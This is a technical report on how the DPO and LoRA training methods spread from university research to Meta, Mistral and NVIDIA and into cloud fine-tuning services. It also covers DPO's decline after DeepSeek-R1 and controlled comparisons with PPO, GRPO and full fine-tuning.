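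The method took little effort to try. The paper's appendix gives the loss function in a few lines of code, and *RLHF progress*, a late-2023 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says that adding it to a standard training library takes four to six lines. Even so, about five months passed before a DPO model attracted much attention. Lambert attributes the delay to the search for the right data and settings, especially "surprisingly low learning rates". The learning rate determines how much the weights change at each step.

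Zephyr-β changed opinions of DPO when Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) released it in October 2023 with the paper *Zephyr*. They worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After SFT, they ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a new dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, and a typical experiment took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips.

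Zephyr-β scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4. Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times larger and had gone through Meta's full RLHF process, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, another test, Llama 2 Chat scored slightly higher. Zephyr-β was also much weaker than the proprietary models in mathematics and coding, and the team had not considered safety. But the model showed that a small group could do useful preference training in an afternoon without paying annotators.

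The learning rate probably explains less of the delay than Lambert's account suggests. The Stanford paper's default was 10⁻⁶, only twice Zephyr's (though with a different optimizer), so anyone who copied the published settings would have started close to a working value. Lambert compared Zephyr's rate with 3 × 10⁻⁴, a common default for other kinds of training and 600 times as high. The data may have mattered at least as much. Lambert suspected at the time that something about UltraFeedback helped DPO. If so, the spread of this university method depended partly on GPT-4, which produced UltraFeedback's ratings.

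*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2023) applied DPO to a 70-billion-parameter model a month after Zephyr. The team, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, reused Zephyr's settings on a version of Llama 2 and was surprised that they still worked. Training took about seven days on Google's TPU chips. Lambert, a co-author of both papers, wrote in Interconnects that this was the first time in Lambert's machine-learning career that a first run had succeeded.

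The results were more mixed than the paper's summary, which describes large gains in open-ended answers "without degrading model capabilities". The 70-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, while its knowledge and coding scores barely changed. But its score on TydiQA, a test of answering questions in many languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Because of that drop, the average over seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1.

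The gains are also somewhat less convincing because GPT-4 both rated the training pairs and judged the tests. A model that learned to produce answers GPT-4 rates highly would do well on AlpacaEval whether or not people preferred those answers. Lambert raised this problem in the same post, and also wrote of having not yet heard of any company using DPO for a model behind a commercial API, and of knowing at least one that had tried the method and decided against it.

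### Adoption by Mistral, NVIDIA and Meta

The first remark was soon out of date. On 11 December 2023, Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and stated in *Mixtral of experts* (2023) that it had trained the model with SFT and DPO. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the technical paper that followed in January, describes the same two steps. Mistral was already running Mixtral, presumably the Instruct version, behind one of its API services.

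| Model | Developer | Largest size (parameters) | Published | Months after the DPO paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-β | Hugging Face | 7 billion | Oct 2023 | 5 |
| Tülu 2 | Ai2 and University of Washington | 70 billion | Nov 2023 | 6 |
| Mixtral Instruct | Mistral | 47 billion | Dec 2023 | 7 |
| Nemotron-4 | NVIDIA | 340 billion | Jun 2024 | 13 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 405 billion | Jul 2024 | 14 |

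The adoption lag is seven months if Mistral counts as a frontier developer and more than a year if it doesn't. Mistral compared Mixtral with GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 had been available since March 2023, so Mixtral was some way behind the best models. Under a stricter definition, the first clear case is Llama 3 or perhaps Nemotron-4, which Lambert lists among the models that used DPO.

The 14 months Meta took to adopt DPO mostly reflect the time between two generations of its models. Meta trained Llama 2 with several rounds of rejection sampling and PPO, and published it in July 2023, only two months after the DPO paper. (In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers and a reward model picks the best one to train on.) Meta used DPO in the next generation, which was about the first realistic opportunity.

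In the table, a university published the method first, then a small company found settings that worked, and a non-profit showed that they also worked on a model ten times larger. The larger developers disclosed using the method only after that. Some of them may have been experimenting with it privately all along, but by late 2023 any lab could read a public recipe for a 70-billion-parameter model.

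### How Meta used DPO in Llama 3

Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO took less compute than PPO on large models and gave better results, particularly on tests of how well a model follows instructions, such as IFEval. The paper gives no figures with this statement, so outsiders can't tell how large either advantage was or how carefully Meta had tuned PPO.

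DPO probably needs less compute than PPO because it trains only on answers that already exist. In PPO, the model must generate new answers throughout training, which is slow for a network with 405 billion parameters, and the reward model must score them all.

Meta repeated the following steps in six rounds:

1. Annotators compared answers from two different models and rated how much better one was on a four-level scale. Sometimes they then edited the better answer to improve it further.
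2. Engineers trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs of similar quality.
3. A strong model from the previous round typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best.
4. Engineers fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected answers, together with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-written data.
5. They applied DPO, mainly using the latest comparisons.

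They also averaged the weights of models from different experiments at each stage. The best models then produced the answers for the next round.

DPO's main selling point was that it needed no reward model, but Meta kept one to choose examples for SFT, so DPO replaced only the PPO part of RLHF. Meta's repeated training rounds partly offset the limits of a fixed dataset. The latest comparisons came from the strongest recent models, so DPO trained on answers close to those the new model would have generated.

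Meta used another outside method to generate the many answers needed in the third step. PagedAttention, a memory-saving technique developed mainly at UC Berkeley, more than doubled throughput.

Meta made two changes to the DPO loss. The first was to exclude the special tokens that mark where a message begins and ends. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta suspected that this was why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

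The second change added an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2, to counteract the weakness described above, in which that answer becomes less probable. Meta took this fix from other recent research. Lambert had predicted in late 2023 that people would add terms to DPO's loss once they had more experience using it.

Meta kept β at 0.1 but used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times Zephyr's. Ivison and colleagues had described the lower rate as "required" for stable training. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the right learning rate also depends on the data, the loss and how many examples go into each step. But Meta's success suggests that the very low rate was specific to one early recipe rather than a general requirement of DPO.

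### Decline after DeepSeek-R1

In November 2024, DPO still looked like a permanent part of post-training. That month Ai2 published *Tulu 3* (2024), which used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Ai2 released a checkpoint after each stage for models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so anyone can measure what DPO contributed.

DeepSeek released R1 two months later. Finbarr Timbers, a former Ai2 colleague of Lambert's, told him in a mid-2026 Interconnects conversation (*Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*) that DPO "starts to disappear at this point from the leading recipes", and that basically everyone had dropped it except Ai2, which still used it for OLMo 3. Developers still used human preferences, but now included them in the reward during reinforcement learning.

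The release of R1 in January 2025 was more of a turning point for other developers than for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had already trained V3, the model before R1, with SFT and reinforcement learning and no DPO stage. R1's results gave other developers a reason to organize their recipes around large-scale reinforcement learning.

Lambert and Timbers explained the decline differently. Lambert suggested that DPO has less to correct as the rest of the training process improves. In SFT, OLMo 3 was trained largely to imitate answers from other companies' models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek. These answers can be quite unlike what the base model would write, and imitating them leaves flaws that DPO helps correct. Large developers increasingly generate SFT data with their own specialized models, which leaves fewer flaws. Lambert called this a hypothesis and still expected DPO to be worthwhile for a team building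 its first recipe.

Timbers thought fashion had played a part in DPO's exit from leading recipes. Labs had also largely given up traditional RLHF, yet NVIDIA reported big gains from including an RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super. Timbers took this as a sign that some recipe changes follow trends rather than a full set of experiments.

Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a more technical explanation, the common view that DPO has a lower ceiling than reinforcement learning because DPO trains on answers from earlier versions of the model or from other models. When a program can check the answers, a lab can use reinforcement learning to keep improving a model by generating and checking more of them. DPO gains much less from extra computing unless somebody also collects new comparisons, as Meta did in each of its six rounds.

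This last explanation seems the strongest, because it accounts for the timing. DPO's weaknesses were known in 2023, but labs used it anyway while the alternative was PPO with an imperfect reward model. They moved away from it after R1 showed how well reinforcement learning could work with rewards that were harder to exploit. No lab has published a test that would settle the question, such as measuring the effect of adding a DPO stage to a 2026 recipe.

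### What replaced DPO

RLVR became the central method. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the simplest version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model without SFT. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning in the required format. It learned to reflect on its work and try other approaches, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore brought SFT back for R1.

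By 2026, several developers had added multi-teacher distillation from specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. At each token of the student model's answer, training moves the student's probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. Developers adopted this method partly because, when they trained a model on every subject in a single run, improving it in one area eventually made it worse in another, and partly because different teams can build specialists in parallel.

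Neither replacement has as clear an outside origin as DPO. Ai2 coined the term RLVR in the Tülu 3 paper for a training stage that followed DPO rather than replacing it. Without using the name, DeepSeek described similar training in its V3 report only a month later, too soon to have learned the technique from Ai2. The widespread use of the term is therefore not evidence that labs adopted a non-profit's method. Multi-teacher distillation in its current form came from Xiaomi, a company.

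### Remaining users

OLMo 3, which Ai2 released in late 2025, is the clearest recent example of a model trained with DPO. Its reasoning and chat versions both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Ai2 built the preference pairs by taking chosen answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. This approach, known as delta learning, rests on the idea that a consistent difference in quality within each pair matters more than which models wrote the answers. The SmolLM 3 team independently arrived at the same pairing for its own open model, also released in 2025.

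Lambert has said that OLMo 3's recipe doesn't represent what frontier labs do. The recipe stayed simple partly because Ai2 had too few people to run a more complicated one. It is therefore evidence that DPO remains useful at a non-profit with limited resources, but provides little evidence about whether larger developers should have kept DPO.

The Interconnects review also outlines six recipes from 2026: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. None of the outlines includes a DPO stage, but each is only a few lines long and could easily omit a minor step. Xiaomi, for instance, trained its specialist models with what Lambert calls older-style recipes, which might include DPO.

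NVIDIA used DPO in Nemotron-4 and in some smaller Nemotron models. Lambert guessed that Nemotron 3 Ultra had dropped DPO but had not confirmed this. DPO appears to be no longer a main stage in the best-known open recipes, though some leading developers may still use it.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Lambert's list of prominent DPO models includes none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Lambert and Timbers' review describes closed recipes in 2024, when DPO was most popular, only as having "many stages of RLHF", which could mean PPO, DPO or a mixture.

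Lambert says that one company had rejected DPO by late 2023, but also that people in "top labs" were getting immense benefit from it. Lambert doesn't name the company or the labs.

In December 2024 OpenAI began offering customers preference fine-tuning, which uses DPO to train an OpenAI model on the customer's own pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OpenAI therefore had working DPO code and considered the method good enough to sell. But customers usually have a small dataset and want a cheap, predictable way to adjust a finished model. OpenAI has far more data and computing, and could well use something else for its own models. Timbers thought in mid-2026 that OpenAI might be closing its fine-tuning services, but wasn't sure.

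Google's documented interest in DPO is in research. Google DeepMind researchers published a theoretical analysis of the method in 2023, arguing that it still relies on turning people's pairwise choices into scores for single answers. This is evidence that people at the company understood DPO well, but not that they trained Gemini with it. Anthropic's known link to DPO is that the Stanford group used its public preference data to develop the method. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic ever used DPO to train Claude.

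## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning in labs' products and services

Several companies let customers train a model on their own data and host the resulting model for them, as OpenAI did when it began selling fine-tuning with DPO. Keeping a full copy of a large model for every customer would be expensive. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and freezes the rest, makes these services much cheaper to run. The main public evidence of which companies use this method is their product documentation.

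### How LoRA works

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each weight matrix W of the pretrained model unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. If W has d rows and k columns, a full correction would need d × k numbers. LoRA builds the correction from two thin matrices instead, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The adapted layer computes

output = Wx + (α ÷ r) × BAx

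where x is the layer's input and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. The number r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can have. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B and A have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full matrix's count.

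Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting even a huge model takes only a simple, low-rank change to its weights. In their GPT-3 experiments, a rank of one or two could be enough, although the matrices allowed a rank of 12,288. When they used a rank of 4 and adapted only the query and value matrices, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, roughly the size of the frozen weights alone, because the optimizer keeps running averages only for the weights it trains. Each chip also processed 43.1 tokens per second instead of 32.5, which cuts training time by about a quarter.

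After training, an engineer can add the correction to W once and store the sum. The resulting model has the same size and speed as the original.

### From adapters to QLoRA

Methods of this kind predate LoRA. Researchers at Oxford added small trainable modules, called adapters, to image-recognition networks in 2017. A team from Google with academic co-authors brought the idea to language models in 2019, inserting small new layers between the existing ones.

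Adapter layers add few calculations, but a chip has to run them one after another. Hu and colleagues timed this on a medium-sized GPT-2. When the model processed 32 texts of 512 tokens at once, two kinds of adapter slowed it by 2% to 3%. With a single text of 128 tokens, the slowdown was 21% to 30%. A live service often handles short requests one by one, so adapters slow the model most where users would notice.

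Prefix tuning, which two Stanford researchers published in early 2021, trains a set of numbers that the network treats like extra tokens in front of the text. By design, these extra tokens leave less room for text in the length the model can handle. The Microsoft team, which had developed a competing method, also found prefix tuning hard to optimize and reported that adding trainable weights sometimes made the results worse.

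The most important later contribution was QLoRA, which Tim Dettmers, the first author of LLM.int8(), and three colleagues at the University of Washington published in May 2023. QLoRA stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the tiny changes made in ordinary training would disappear in rounding. LoRA never changes the frozen weights, so only B and A need the higher precision. QLoRA also spaces the 16 values to suit the bell-shaped distribution of a network's weights, which reduces the rounding error.

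Full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision takes more than 780 GB of memory, or about 12 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and eight for the optimizer's running averages. LoRA eliminates nearly all of this except the 130 GB for the weights. Stored in 4 bits each, the weights take about 33 GB, and the Washington group kept total memory use under 48 GB, which fits on one professional graphics card.

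Google offers QLoRA to its cloud customers. Google Cloud's *LoRA and QLoRA recommendations for LLMs* states that QLoRA's peak memory use is about 75% lower than LoRA's, as expected from the reduction from 16 bits to 4, and recommends LoRA for customers who care more about speed. The page documents that Google adopted a university method in a running service, but it is undated, so it doesn't show how long adoption took.

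Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is still only partly an outside success, since the version that cloud companies usually name is Microsoft's LoRA.

### Which fine-tuning services use LoRA

Microsoft is the most explicit about its method, writing "We use low-rank adaptation (LoRA)" in *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, its guide to tuning OpenAI's models and some open ones on Azure. The guide then inaccurately describes LoRA as replacing the original matrix with a lower-rank approximation and training a subset of its important parameters. LoRA actually keeps the original matrix and trains new weights. The passage is still good evidence that the service uses LoRA, though it is unreliable on the details. It refers only to supervised training, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft also uses LoRA for reinforcement fine-tuning, the only kind it offers for o4-mini and GPT-5.

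Microsoft was using LoRA by May 2024, when one of its forum moderators told a customer that Azure OpenAI fine-tunes models this way (santoshkc, 2024, *What fine tune method is used under the fine-tune API for gpt-3.5*). That is at most 35 months after the LoRA paper, but Microsoft was putting its own invention into its own product. The moderator's answer doesn't show how OpenAI tuned models in the separate service it ran itself.

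Google is less direct about Gemini. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can choose an "adapter size" that influences the number of trainable parameters. Google Cloud lists sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. These are most likely LoRA ranks, but they could also be the widths of an older type of adapter. Google does name LoRA for open models such as Llama 3.1. For open models it also offers full fine-tuning, which Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes as more expensive but with "higher quality potential".

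Amazon uses LoRA for Nova, its family of models. AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* lists LoRA and full-rank training as options for customers.

There is no comparable evidence for Claude, which Amazon's customers could also fine-tune. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* announced the service in July 2024, and the service became generally available that November. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* never mentions LoRA. In it, Amazon promises to make a separate copy of the model for each customer and train that copy. Taken literally, this sounds like full fine-tuning, but the promise appears in a passage about data security, and Amazon could just as well attach an adapter to a private copy.

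Tinker, a training service from the start-up Thinking Machines, is built around LoRA. According to the *Tinker Documentation* as of November 2025, LoRA was the only option for tuning open models such as Llama and Qwen, and full fine-tuning was planned. The company warns that LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, often 20 to 100 times as high. People who reuse their full fine-tuning settings often conclude that LoRA works badly. DPO users also had to change the usual learning rate, in their case by lowering it, and with either method the wrong rate could make a first trial fail even though the method was good.

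| Service | Models | Documented method | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and others | LoRA | May 2024 |
| Gemini tuning on Google Cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | Adapters, probably LoRA | Undated |
| Open-model tuning on Google Cloud | Llama 3.1 and others | LoRA or full fine-tuning | Undated |
| Nova on Amazon SageMaker | Amazon Nova | LoRA or full fine-tuning | Undated; service announced July 2025 |
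| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Not stated | November 2024 |
| Tinker | Llama, Qwen and others | LoRA only | November 2025 |

### Storage, swapping and batching

These services need many versions of one model, the situation LoRA suits best. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 would take up 35 TB, compared with about 354 GB for one shared copy and 100 LoRA files.

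Disk space is cheap, though, and LoRA saves more by reducing the memory needed on the chips that run the model. Holding 350 GB of weights in memory takes at least five chips with 80 GB each. A hundred separate copies would need at least 500 chips, which would sit idle whenever their customers had no requests. With LoRA, a company can keep one copy loaded and swap only the corrections, called adapters. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, which teaches students to use Tinker, gives a typical adapter's size as tens of megabytes.

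Swapping alone doesn't let two customers use the model at the same time, because once an engineer adds one customer's correction to W, the combined weights are wrong for everyone else. The Microsoft team acknowledged this limitation and suggested keeping the corrections separate from W when speed matters less.

Suppose a bank and a retailer each send a request. The chip multiplies both inputs by W in one batch, then passes the bank's input through the bank's A and B and the retailer's input through the retailer's. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, this second step adds only 0.78% more multiplications, although many small operations use a chip less efficiently than one large one. University groups developed systems that do this efficiently for large numbers of adapters, including Punica (University of Washington and Duke) and S-LoRA (mainly UC Berkeley and Stanford), which both appeared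 in late 2023.

Microsoft began previewing a service of this kind in October 2026. Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* gives the example of a company that tunes one Qwen model separately for customer support and finance, then runs both versions on the same chips. The company can replace or delete either adapter without changing the other, but the two compete for the same capacity. The preview covers four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B, so it doesn't show how Microsoft hosts tuned versions of OpenAI's closed models.

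Amazon's terms also suggest that LoRA is popular because it lowers serving costs. When Amazon introduced Nova customization in AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025), it offered on-demand use only for models tuned with parameter-efficient methods. Customers who trained all the weights had to buy reserved capacity. One would expect these terms if Amazon can share a base model among LoRA customers but must set chips aside for each fully tuned model.

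Azure's prices fit the explanation less well. Microsoft charges by the hour for hosting a tuned OpenAI model even if nobody uses it, and deletes deployments that have been idle for more than 15 days. If many customers shared one base model, an idle adapter would cost Microsoft very little. Either Microsoft reserves some capacity for each tuned model or it keeps the savings from sharing, and outsiders can't tell which.

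### Apple's on-device adapters

A phone has too little memory for several language models, so Apple had much the same problem as a cloud company. In June 2024, Apple described an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters that uses LoRA adapters for different tasks, such as summarizing messages and proofreading. A rank-16 adapter takes up tens of megabytes. The phone loads the adapter for the current task, keeps it in memory temporarily, then swaps it for another.

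Apple also trained LoRA adapters to recover the accuracy lost when it compressed the model's weights to an average of less than four bits each. These adapters were part of the product Apple shipped, rather than an option for customers who wanted their own version. The lag is at most 36 months, though a model this small is well below the frontier.

In 2025 Apple let app developers train adapters too. Each adapter works with only one version of the base model, so developers have to train a new one when Apple updates the model. All LoRA adapters have this weakness, because B and A encode a correction to the specific W they were trained with.

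### Services that closed or changed in 2026

Finbarr Timbers suspected that OpenAI was closing its fine-tuning services, and he was right, at least for self-serve customers. OpenAI stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it cut off those who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will end new training jobs for everyone else on 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working only as long as their base models do, which for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 means until 14 January 2027.

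Microsoft, by contrast, let current customers continue to train two of these models, as its employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in February in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. The post mentions hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens, so there was still demand for tuned versions of fairly old models.

OpenAI's decision also affects the supply of outside methods. The service let people without access to the weights test a training idea on a commercial model, as Tan's group did with inoculation prompting. Researchers can still fine-tune open models on Tinker or their own computers, and some OpenAI models on Azure, but they are losing the most direct way to experiment on OpenAI's closed models.

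Amazon's customers can no longer fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku. Amazon withdrew the model from most regions on 10 September 2026, according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, and scheduled its removal from the rest for November. New fine-tuning probably ended by March in most regions, because AWS blocks it once a model enters the "Legacy" stage, which lasts at least six months for this model.

Google still offers its tuning service but has moved it from Vertex AI to the renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Its *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows customers how to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is newer than the models whose adapter sizes are listed.

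### LoRA in the main training run

Google's adapter sizes are no evidence that Google used adapters to make Gemini, because they apply only to tuning a finished model.

Labs probably train all the weights in pretraining and large-scale SFT. A lab preparing one main model doesn't need to store a hundred variants compactly, and it already owns the chips for full training. LoRA can also absorb only a limited amount of new information. As a rough rule for supervised fine-tuning, Thinking Machines recommends at least as many LoRA weights as there are tokens in the example answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, adapting every matrix in the network's layers gives about 84 million trainable weights at Tinker's default rank of 32, and 336 million at 128, the highest rank Tinker offered. A set of 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used for R1, would contain 800 million tokens if the answers averaged 1,000 tokens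 each, and pretraining uses trillions.

For reinforcement learning, however, Thinking Machines reports that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning, even at low ranks, because the model learns only a small amount of information. This may remove the main technical objection to using it in one of the most important stages of modern training, and LoRA's lower memory needs could appeal even to a large lab.

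At least one developer did use LoRA to train a model it released. For Phi-4-multimodal, released in early 2025, Microsoft froze a small language model and trained LoRA adapters that let it handle images and speech. The original model's text abilities stayed intact because its weights did not change. Like a cloud service, Microsoft used LoRA to add abilities without making another full model, and it was again using its own method.

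Other cases could be hard to spot, because once a lab has added a correction to W, the finished model has ordinary weight matrices and no separate adapter. If a developer publishes the weights from before and after a training stage, anyone can subtract one set from the other and check whether the difference has a low rank. Outsiders can't do this for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

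## What controlled comparisons say about adopted methods

Published controlled comparisons only partly support the simplest explanation for the spread of DPO and LoRA, which is that they worked better than the alternatives. In these comparisons, researchers train the same starting model on the same data with each method. A carefully tuned PPO usually scored higher than DPO, and LoRA matches full fine-tuning only under certain conditions.

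### DPO against PPO in 2024

The best-known comparisons appeared in April and June 2024, at least four months after Mistral released its first DPO model. They are mostly of historical interest now that leading developers have moved on from both methods.

Xu, Fu and colleagues, mainly from Tsinghua University, asked in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) why DPO did so well on academic benchmarks when, by their account, ChatGPT and Claude were both trained with PPO. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the current model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of test cases labels them, and DPO runs again.

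| Task and starting model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming, Code Llama 34B | Solved within five attempts | 38.6% | Not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Contest programming, Code Llama 34B | Solved with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 programs | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

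PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time. Plain DPO managed only 55.4% when it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions. It reached 95.8% after the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe answers, then removed every training pair in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its answers were much less helpful.

The DPO model's 0% on contest problems is weaker evidence against DPO than it seems. The model wrote meaningless snippets of code, so the training run had probably broken down.

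Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to how it handles answers that nobody has compared. Suppose a starting model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the only annotation says that A is better than B. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever B's probability is zero, even if the model gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. PPO can't produce that model, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model would be infinite.

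PPO had a more practical weakness, which was its sensitivity to implementation details. With a batch size of 64 and no special adjustments, it cut the score on introductory programming from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the training signal within each batch brought the score back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference model used in the drift penalty slowly follow the current model raised it further, to 44.4%. A team that tried PPO without these adjustments could reasonably have concluded that it made models worse.

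In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap between the two methods. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, gave both methods the same preference pairs from five datasets, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on every dataset, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with an average of 0.7. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

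PPO's average safety advantage of 2.3 points over DPO came entirely from one dataset, conversations rated by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. Training on those ratings made both models less safe, but the DPO model's safety fell further. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO on average.

The choice of preference data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm did. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset. With the best dataset, switching from DPO to PPO added 1.2 points, and a much larger reward model added another 0.6.

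PPO also takes more compute than DPO, partly because it trains an extra model to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. Ivison and colleagues describe the extra compute as significant but didn't measure it. For a small team, a gain of about a point could easily be worth less than the time spent getting PPO to work. DPO could therefore spread widely even though well-tuned PPO scored higher.

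Meta's finding that DPO performed better for Llama 3 doesn't necessarily conflict with these results. Meta was training much larger models, and it ran DPO in repeated rounds, which is closer to the iterative version.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work suggests that how recently the training answers were generated matters more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's simplified form of PPO. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average.

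Researchers from Meta and New York University trained Llama 3.1 8B and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the training answers. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the starting model scored 47.4%. DPO raised this to 53.7% when all the answers came from the starting model, and to 58.9% when the copy was at most 100 training steps out of date. Updating the copy at every step brought no further gain, with DPO and GRPO both scoring between 58% and 59%.

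The pattern was similar for open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval, with a version of GPT-4 as judge, ordinary DPO won 53.2% of comparisons, GRPO 75.2% and fully online DPO 83.1%. GRPO did better than online DPO on another test with a different judge, so neither of those two was clearly better.

Developers who replaced DPO with reinforcement learning usually changed both the loss function and the source of the training answers. These results suggest that much of the benefit came from changing the source of the answers. They also weaken the case that DPO disappeared from leading recipes because of its loss function, at least for models of this size.

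*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found that rankings can reverse as models grow. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the starting model from the formula, scored 38.7%. At 7 billion, SimPO led with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9% and SFT with 76.4%. Li didn't run GRPO at that size.

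The reversal is weaker evidence than it appears, because the scores partly measure formatting. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model got 62.9% of the problems right, but only 10.7% when the answer also had to be in the required format. Li also switched from full fine-tuning to LoRA for the 7-billion-parameter models without raising the learning rate. That change made little difference for the 3-billion-parameter model, but Li had no fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model for comparison.

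Li also tested 19 alternatives to the standard DPO loss, and none was significantly better. But the test wasn't very sensitive. With five runs each, the best alternative averaged 4.1 points above DPO, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The ranking also depends on the task. The 1.5-billion-parameter models differed by up to 19 points on GSM8K but by about half a point on harder mathematics. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained to write plans for a game-playing or similar agent did slightly better with DPO than with GRPO, succeeding 21% of the time compared with 18%.

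### LoRA against full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), from Columbia University and the company Databricks, tested LoRA on code and mathematics, two subjects in which a model has a lot to learn. They trained Llama 2 7B through continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text or code, and through instruction tuning on questions with answers, using 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and applied LoRA to all the main weight matrices.

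| Training | Test | Full fine-tuning, best score | LoRA at rank 256, best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | HumanEval (short programs) | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | GSM8K | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code, instruction tuning | HumanEval | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | GSM8K | 64.2% | 63.4% |

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to do about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion. In instruction tuning, it matched full fine-tuning, but only at a much higher rank than most people use. After four passes through the code examples, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64.

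The low ranks probably failed because the model needed higher-rank changes. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning during continued pretraining on code produced weight changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter.

LoRA did preserve more of the model's existing abilities. After instruction tuning on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and science, compared with 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64. A company adapting a general assistant might well accept slightly worse code to keep those abilities.

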